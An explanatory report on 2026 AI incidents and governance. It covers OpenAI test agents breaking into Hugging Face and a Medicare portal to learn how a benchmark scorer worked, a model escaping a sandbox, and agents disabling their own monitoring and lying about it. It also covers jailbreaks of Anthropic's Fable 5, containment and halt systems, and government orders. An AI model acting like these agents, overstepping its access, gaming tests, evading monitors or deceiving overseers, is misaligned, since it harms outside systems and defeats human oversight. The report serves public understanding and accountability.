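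In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government did not learn of it until September, at least nine weeks later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Such a delay makes even a minor intrusion hard to deal with, because a system's owner cannot look for damage or ask anyone to stop the agent until it knows about the intrusion.

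Agents also spent about two months using DseWiki, a nearly dormant German programming wiki, as a message board. Fortune (2026) reported that they made more than 15,000 edits, some sharing tips on cheating and hacking. The wiki's moderators started deleting the pages in June, but agents tried to continue elsewhere on the site, and only OpenAI could switch them off. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but an independent group of researchers, the Nightingale collective, revealed the episode.

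### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and limited internal data. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

| Date in July | Event | Days since the first commands |
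|---|---|---|
| 11 | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers | 0 |
| 13 | The known intrusion ends | 2 |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source | 5 |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI reveals agents attacking its own systems | 8 |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly | 10 |
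| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | 14 |
| 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family of models | 18 |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the weakness, removed the attacker's access, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked stolen credentials. It could do this without knowing whose model was behind the attack. The attack may also have faded because many of the agents stopped early on 12 July when their test runs ended. Outside investigators could not establish why the runs ended.

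Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack records with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours rather than days.

Blocking the agents at Hugging Face did not stop them at OpenAI, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. The alert on 19 July concerned this activity, but nobody at OpenAI linked it to Hugging Face at first. The next day, OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which recognised the credentials. OpenAI identified the source of the attack nine days after the first commands and four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure.

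OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs shortly after it started to investigate the alert. Even though it owned the models, it needed nine more days to find and shut down the last version from the model's family.

### Hundreds of agents and a mistaken belief

OpenAI let three investigators from METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

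The agents seem to have been looking for information about how the test was scored more than for the answers. ExploitGym gives each agent a program to break into, and the agent proves its success by submitting a piece of hidden data called a flag. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the programs, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how that check worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

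OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a set of 198, out of 898 in the full test, that none of the company's models had ever solved. Training had also rewarded some agents for probing the systems around them, which may have made the model more likely to do so again. Removing impossible tasks and faulty rewards would reduce the risk at its source, though OpenAI cannot always know in advance which tasks are impossible.

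The agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised the attack as outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as permission, although neither agent had authority over Hugging Face's servers.

Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's later analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. The absence of malice matters for how developers train the next model, but Hugging Face still had to respond to a break-in.

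METR's findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. OpenAI paid no fee but supplied free computing credits, and it could redact non-public information. METR says it disclosed in the report every redaction important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover the warnings in May or OpenAI's handling of the affair, so the evidence on those still comes mainly from the company.

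After the agents were stopped, Hugging Face had to replace credentials and rebuild machines. The agents had also copied some private data into public datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. At OpenAI, agents running on a different model found a stored key that the earlier agents had left behind, and on 19 July they used it to regain administrator control of the shared server. Cleaning up after halted agents therefore also helps contain later ones.

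### The August and September pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety work. Eight days later, its largest planned training run was still on hold, while some smaller projects were slowly resuming. As a condition of restarting, OpenAI required automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the July break-in.

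The second pause followed a much smaller incident. On 20 September, OpenAI asked a research model to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Zinner (2026) describes in *What Would It Take to Restart?* how the model contacted a public chatbot from inside a sandbox that was supposed to have no live internet access. After the first answer, it sent 18 more questions, most containing clues about the author.

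OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models that day and did not resume until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed. The decision to stop was still far quicker and broader than the one on 27 June, when staff let a test continue even though agents were using it to attack the company's own network.

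OpenAI then published more of its past incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 incidents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. OpenAI separately disclosed two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol that the UK AI Security Institute had found during an evaluation. The institute had not told the agents exactly how they could use the internet, which may have contributed to the actions.

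Other developers have had similar accidents, including the four cases at Anthropic in which Claude models entered outside systems during tests. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported others at Meta and Google.

### OpenAI's safeguards as of November

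OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to the public. A model must pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. Reviewing models only before release would have missed the main model in the July break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

Frontier training no longer has live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Such a rule could have ended the training runs of 26 May, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face. It also means nobody has to judge whether a contact is serious enough to stop the job, which is the judgement that failed on 27 June.

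An agent trained offline, using only an imitation of the internet, first encounters the real one when staff or customers start to use it, and may behave differently there. The review before internal use therefore has to consider how closely the imitation matched the real internet.

OpenAI also has its strongest models continually attack its containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these tests found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. But these models may miss a gap that a stronger successor would find, so good results with them don't show that the containment will hold the next model.

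Another measure is the safety case, which the California rules also require of robotaxi companies. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI developers cannot yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

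To argue that a training run cannot harm outsiders, OpenAI would need evidence that the sandbox has no live connection, that determined attacks on the sandbox have failed, and that staff could halt the run in time if both of those claims were wrong. Supporting the last claim requires figures for how quickly monitoring detects a problem and how quickly the halt works. OpenAI would also be judging its own argument unless it gave an outsider the power to reject it.

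### What the 35 seconds measure

OpenAI now carries out halts through a central system called Control Room, which it announced in November. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how OpenAI's Control Room halts research jobs. Each job needs permission whenever it requests more output from a model. To halt a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the servers that run the model refuse the job's next request. The halt can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because those servers briefly store earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

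If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests until it works again. A fault could halt a great deal of research, but OpenAI can usually tolerate losing a few hours of training. A hospital could not accept the same design for a system that its patients depend on. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research. The company has separate arrangements for taking down the services that customers use.

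The 35 seconds are execution time, one of the three delays in the timing condition for a successful intervention. OpenAI has also limited part of the decision time. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The activity could therefore continue for 30 minutes and 35 seconds after an alert, and the decision would take up 98% of that time.

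Hugging Face recorded about 17,000 actions over a weekend in the July attack, or roughly six a minute if spread evenly over two days. At that rate, the agents would have taken three or four more actions during the 35 seconds and about 180 during the full half hour. But a faster halt would have made almost no difference in July without faster detection, because OpenAI's first alert came eight days after the agents' first commands, by which time they had taken all 17,000 actions.

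The monitoring can also pause a job automatically, which almost eliminates decision time when it detects the danger. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. With that much warning, even a half-hour decision would have been fast enough. OpenAI already had similar monitors in July but was not running them on these tests, so extending their coverage is probably a large improvement.

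The estimate is probably optimistic, however, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the July incident. They should be good at recognising a similar incident but may do worse on something new. In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

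Control Room also cannot remove what agents have left on other people's computers, such as the program they installed on Hugging Face's servers in July to fetch and run commands.

### Can a developer stop itself?

OpenAI presents the July break-in as a "warning shot" and its pauses as evidence that it responded. It delayed frontier research at considerable cost, admitted that it had missed early signals, and invited outside investigators before its own inquiry had finished. In September it paused after an incident that apparently harmed nobody, though no law required it to. This supports the view that a developer can pause voluntarily, even when doing so is expensive.

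The pauses are weaker evidence that OpenAI will stop in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Fifty-five days passed between the first known internet access on 26 May and 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents' role. The company had full control over the models throughout, but the people who saw the problem either did not stop the work or did not reach those who would have.

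Critics also question whether OpenAI followed its own rules. If a model reaches a "Critical" level of danger, OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to strengthen safeguards during development and to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate ones. One test of the Critical level is whether a model can carry out an entirely new attack strategy against a well-defended target, given only a general goal. In Fortune (2026), AI safety experts argued that the July model may have reached that level.

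The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. Woodward, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, said the agent had combined several weaknesses but had not invented a wholly new hacking method. By that account, OpenAI may not have crossed its line. Woodward still considered it "probably slightly reckless in some ways" to let the agent get so far. The framework leaves the judgement to OpenAI, whose leadership can reject its safety group's advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

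No outsider had clear authority to order a halt. Hugging Face could defend only its own servers, and Australia did not know about the Medicare intrusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* pointed out that Europe's reporting rules might not cover the unreleased model that did most of the damage. The US government might have improvised, as it did in June when it used an export rule against Anthropic, but nobody had passed on the warnings it would have needed to act.

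OpenAI also made the decision to restart. Zinner asks whether a company that has just lost control of a model should be the only one to decide when it is safe to try again. OpenAI published a detailed account of its new containment on 23 October, 22 days after the pause ended, so outsiders could assess the reasons for restarting only in retrospect.

METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that the investigations would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts sooner. That would be too slow to help decide whether to stop an agent immediately, but the findings could inform the decision to restart it.

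OpenAI now says it wants Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements, and it has backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. To address the failures of 2026, such rules would need to require companies to report unauthorised internet access before it becomes a break-in, and let a regulator halt a test that a company wants to continue.

### California's lawsuit

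California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The reasoning resembles that of an ordinary negligence case, in which a company is liable for harm it could have foreseen and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. On this theory, OpenAI could be liable even though nobody had instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face.

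OpenAI's own reports contain evidence for both sides. The agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses in a sandbox that the company had tested, so it could argue that it could not have predicted this attack. The state can point to the warnings of 26 May and 27 June, and to OpenAI's admission that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's investigation also found that agents had already used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials on 13 and 26 May. Much may depend on whether anyone at the company knew that at the time, and on what exactly had to be foreseeable, since it is much easier to foresee that an agent with reduced safeguards might enter somebody's system than to foresee how it would do so.

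The suit came four months after the break-in, too late to limit the damage. It could still make developers more careful by increasing the legal risk of ignoring an alarm, and it may reveal internal records that METR's investigation did not cover. It could also make other companies less candid, since OpenAI's detailed account of its mistakes now helps the state's case. While drafting its report, METR similarly worried that harsh findings might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce the incentive to keep quiet, because a company that did so would risk a penalty for its silence as well as for the incident.

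## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On Friday 12 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so within hours, that same evening, it cut off every customer's access to both models. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

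Lutnick acted under export-control law, which is meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the US government had never before used this law to pull a commercial AI product off the market.

### One model, two releases

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. That ability can help a hospital's security team find and repair holes in its network, or help a criminal break in. On 9 June, Anthropic therefore released Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, only to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Perez notes that the programme had started in April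 with roughly fifty organisations.

Everyone else got Fable 5. Its main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of dangerous use. When a request touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the classifiers diverted it to a weaker model.

A classifier can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, leaving a wider "safety margin" than in any earlier release. This annoyed programmers, but someone who got slightly past the classifiers would usually reach only tasks of little use in an attack.

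A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. A minor jailbreak reaches only into the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Before the launch, testers from Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had warned that somebody would probably find one eventually, and it suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

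### Nineteen days offline

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak of Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence before Anthropic gave either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, "until further notice". The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restriction.

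| Date | Event | Customers with access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public (Fable 5) and selected defenders (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | Lutnick imposes the licence requirement | None |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts "trusted partners" | Named US organisations (Mythos 5) |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models | Unchanged until the next day |
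| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide | The public (Fable 5) and approved organisations (Mythos 5) |

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. An attacker can keep trying, however, and if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to lack the detail an attacker needs. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can look for repeated attempts. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

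DW reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify it promptly of significant jailbreaks.

### A nationality rule on a shared service

Anthropic could comply technically because both models ran on servers it controlled, but it had no way to block only the users the order covered. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but it doesn't distinguish a Canadian in Ohio from an American in Ohio. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, describes the global shutdown as the path of least resistance for a cloud service that many customers share.

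Checking each customer's nationality would not have been enough, because an American company can have foreign employees. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company in San Jose, has some Canadian developers who work from Canada. To keep serving Legion, Anthropic would have needed to know which employee was using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

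Even a perfect nationality check would have been poorly matched to the danger, because it would have let an American criminal use the jailbreak while locking out the Canadian developers. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the reported weakness was in Fable's safeguards, so defenders lost a tool because of a fault in a product meant for other users. An order to suspend only Fable, or to send more of its cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, would have fit the stated concern better.

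The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick did not exempt them for Mythos 5 until 26 June, so for two weeks they were legally barred from the model while the company was trying to repair its safeguards.

Legion sued the government on 23 June, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The claim seems overstated. Fable 5 had been public for three days, Legion's competitors lost it too, and most customers could still use Anthropic's older models. Withdrawing a model after a year, when companies had built their products around it, would do much more damage.

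The order also interrupted independent safety testing, because the UK AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when it lost access. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* quotes an open letter in which more than 100 experts argued that the controls had taken the best models away from defenders.

### Export control as an off switch

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires.

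The letter to Anthropic cited two grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule for items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, considers the authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. It defines "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. If those items include tools for cyberattacks, some of a model's answers may count as controlled technology.

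The order's legal basis is weakest on remote access. A customer who uses Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but the model stays on those servers. Mayer Brown points out that the department said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not in itself an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The intelligence rule is also an odd basis for a licence requirement that covers Canadians and Britons.

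Rozenshtein regards the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, as the clearest case of an item the government can legally control. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would not have stopped any customer from using the jailbreak. To do that, Lutnick had to control access to the service, where his legal authority was most doubtful.

Legion asked a federal court to set the order aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. Access returned about a week later, so the case was no longer urgent. No court appears to have decided whether the order was lawful.

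### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, publicly made the government's case. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon usable. He said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official also blamed the company's reaction to the concerns.

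There is a good argument for acting quickly in such a case. Since Fable and Mythos are the same model, only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself thought too dangerous to release widely. An attacker who obtained a working attack would still have it after the model went offline. Officials may also have been right to withhold technical details, which could have helped others repeat the jailbreak. If officials had the facts right, waiting would have raised both the risk and the number of customers a shutdown would disrupt.

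Anthropic disputed those facts. It said it had received only verbal evidence and that the weaknesses found with the jailbreak were minor and already known. When it tested other models, several less capable ones found the same weaknesses. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. If that is right, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable was taken offline, because they could get the same help from other models.

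Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had a great deal at stake. It had recently filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and its latest valuation was above $900 billion. Still, it named the models it compared, and the government published no evidence that the jailbreak gave access to anything more dangerous.

S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment may have come after the order, and the public knows of it only through Anthropic. Still,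 the assessment makes it harder to see why the original safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown.

Some critics suspected that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic, which was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order and linked it to that dispute. Two weeks after the order, the government asked OpenAI to limit a release, which is evidence of a broader concern about cybersecurity, although a request is much milder than an order backed by criminal penalties. Both motives could have been present, but without a published finding, outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

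Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since started to draft a common scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A technique that only reproduces what weaker models offer would score low on the first criterion, even if it were widely shared online. A regulator could check jailbreaks against such a scale, but the companies that sell the models should not be the only ones to decide what score requires taking a model offline.

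### Nobody had defined "safe enough"

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic objected to the procedure. It wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it warned that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

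That warning has some merit. William Reinsch, who once ran the government's export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that no technical fix is permanent or foolproof. If every model has some jailbreak, "until the jailbreak is fixed" is a poor condition for a model's return, because officials could always cite another jailbreak to keep it offline. A workable condition would need to define an acceptable level of risk.

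In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick on 18 June what criteria Anthropic had to meet, how long the decision would take, and who would make it. They believed the law requires the department to take certain steps before controlling an emerging technology, including consulting other agencies and notifying the public, and asked whether it had done so. Kessler confirmed in July that no other agency had conducted a review and argued that an is-informed letter did not need one.

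In practice, Anthropic and the department negotiated the conditions. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes intense daily talks before the model's partial return on 26 June. Lutnick wrote that day that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had also assessed the risk that the model would be diverted to others.

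Parts of this restart were sensible. Mythos 5 returned first to known organisations that defend important systems, and Fable 5 returned to the public after a specific repair that a government laboratory had tested. But on 12 June Anthropic could not have known what it would take to restore access to its models, and if Lutnick had refused, it would have had no published standard to hold him to.

### Executive Order 14,409 and the GPT-5.6 delay

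On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and security. It told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could share their most capable models with the government up to 30 days before release. Developers could also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. A separate clearinghouse would help companies and operators of critical infrastructure share information about software weaknesses.

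Under a clause quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, nothing in that section of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not have created such a requirement by order, because it would need a basis in a law passed by Congress.

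*The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that the letter to Anthropic was exactly the system the order had disclaimed. That slightly overstates the legal case. The clause limits what its own section authorises and does not change export law. Lutnick also acted after the release, so his letter was closer to a recall than to advance approval.

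The practical criticism is stronger. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) points out that Anthropic had previewed the models for the government and worked with it to reduce the risks, but both still went offline three days after launch. A developer could reasonably conclude that it needs the government's agreement before a release, however the order describes the process.

OpenAI was the next to face that choice. It had planned to release its new model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman called the change "bad news" when he announced it, and OpenAI described it as a short-term step. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day, 13 days later than planned.

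No law required OpenAI to wait. Perez attributes the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined by May 2026. The Center for American Progress thinks the treatment of Anthropic mattered more. Kessler gave that view some support when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path.

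Delaying GPT-5.6 disrupted customers much less than withdrawing Fable did. But approval before launch covers only what customers will use, not a developer's own tests. The attack on Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI test three days after the government cleared GPT-5.6.

### No legal process since

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models it covered or who could see it. A secret framework may help officials and the companies that have a copy, but customers, smaller developers and courts cannot use it to check whether the government treats competitors alike.

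By late November, Congress had not created a process for such orders, and the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee. The Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models would also impose a duty of care on AI companies, Stan reported. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overturn the restrictions. These safeguards would not have to slow an emergency order, since the government could act first and publish its reasons within days.

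The Commerce Department could also make its use of this power more predictable without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that it identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control on any model that has them. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on releasing advanced models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

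## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over who controls a deployed model

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours of the June 2026 order because it controlled the servers the model ran on. The US military's versions of Claude run inside government and contractor systems, which Anthropic cannot access. A dispute over who sets the limits on such a model led to two court cases in 2026, after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

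### Two prohibited uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

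In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have met his concern about surveillance.

A Pentagon spokesman said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons without human involvement, WFMD reported. It objected to a supplier setting the limits. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over the department, and gave it three days to accept the clause. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

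Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Two formal designations followed, both dated 3 March, under different procurement laws. CGTN (2026) reported that no US company had ever been publicly designated under these laws, which are meant to protect military systems from enemy sabotage.

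The Justice Department later described a narrower ban, telling the California court that the designation at issue there would not stop contractors from using Claude for non-military work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

### What Anthropic can still change

A supplier's control over a model depends largely on where the model runs.

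| Anthropic's power | Claude on Anthropic's servers | Claude inside Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| See what users ask | Yes | No |
| Block a request as it happens | Yes | No |
| Shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Alter the version in use | Yes, by replacing it | No |
| Shape the next version through training | Yes | Yes, but the Pentagon tests it and decides whether to install it |

A model provider usually controls two of the six places where someone can halt an agent: the model's output and the servers that run the model. Anthropic controls neither inside the Pentagon's systems.

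The Pentagon initially claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract, gave this warning in a four-page memo on 2 March. On 17 March he told the California court that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to do something like this.

Anthropic answered with sworn statements from two senior employees, who said that a deployed model does not change by itself and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

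The government offered no evidence against this account. In his next statement, a week later, Michael dropped the claim about interference during an operation and discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

Training can also block legitimate work without any secret plan. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected malice.

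### The California ruling

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael had listed the company's statements to the press in his memo among the reasons for distrusting it.

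The timing also counted against the government. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, but the memo justifying it is dated the following Monday. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work, and the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had reportedly started using it.

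Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. The law in that case, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as referring to covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had also denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand. It had not shown that it considered less drastic measures, such as ending the contract, which the ruling left it free to do.

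### The appeals court's ruling

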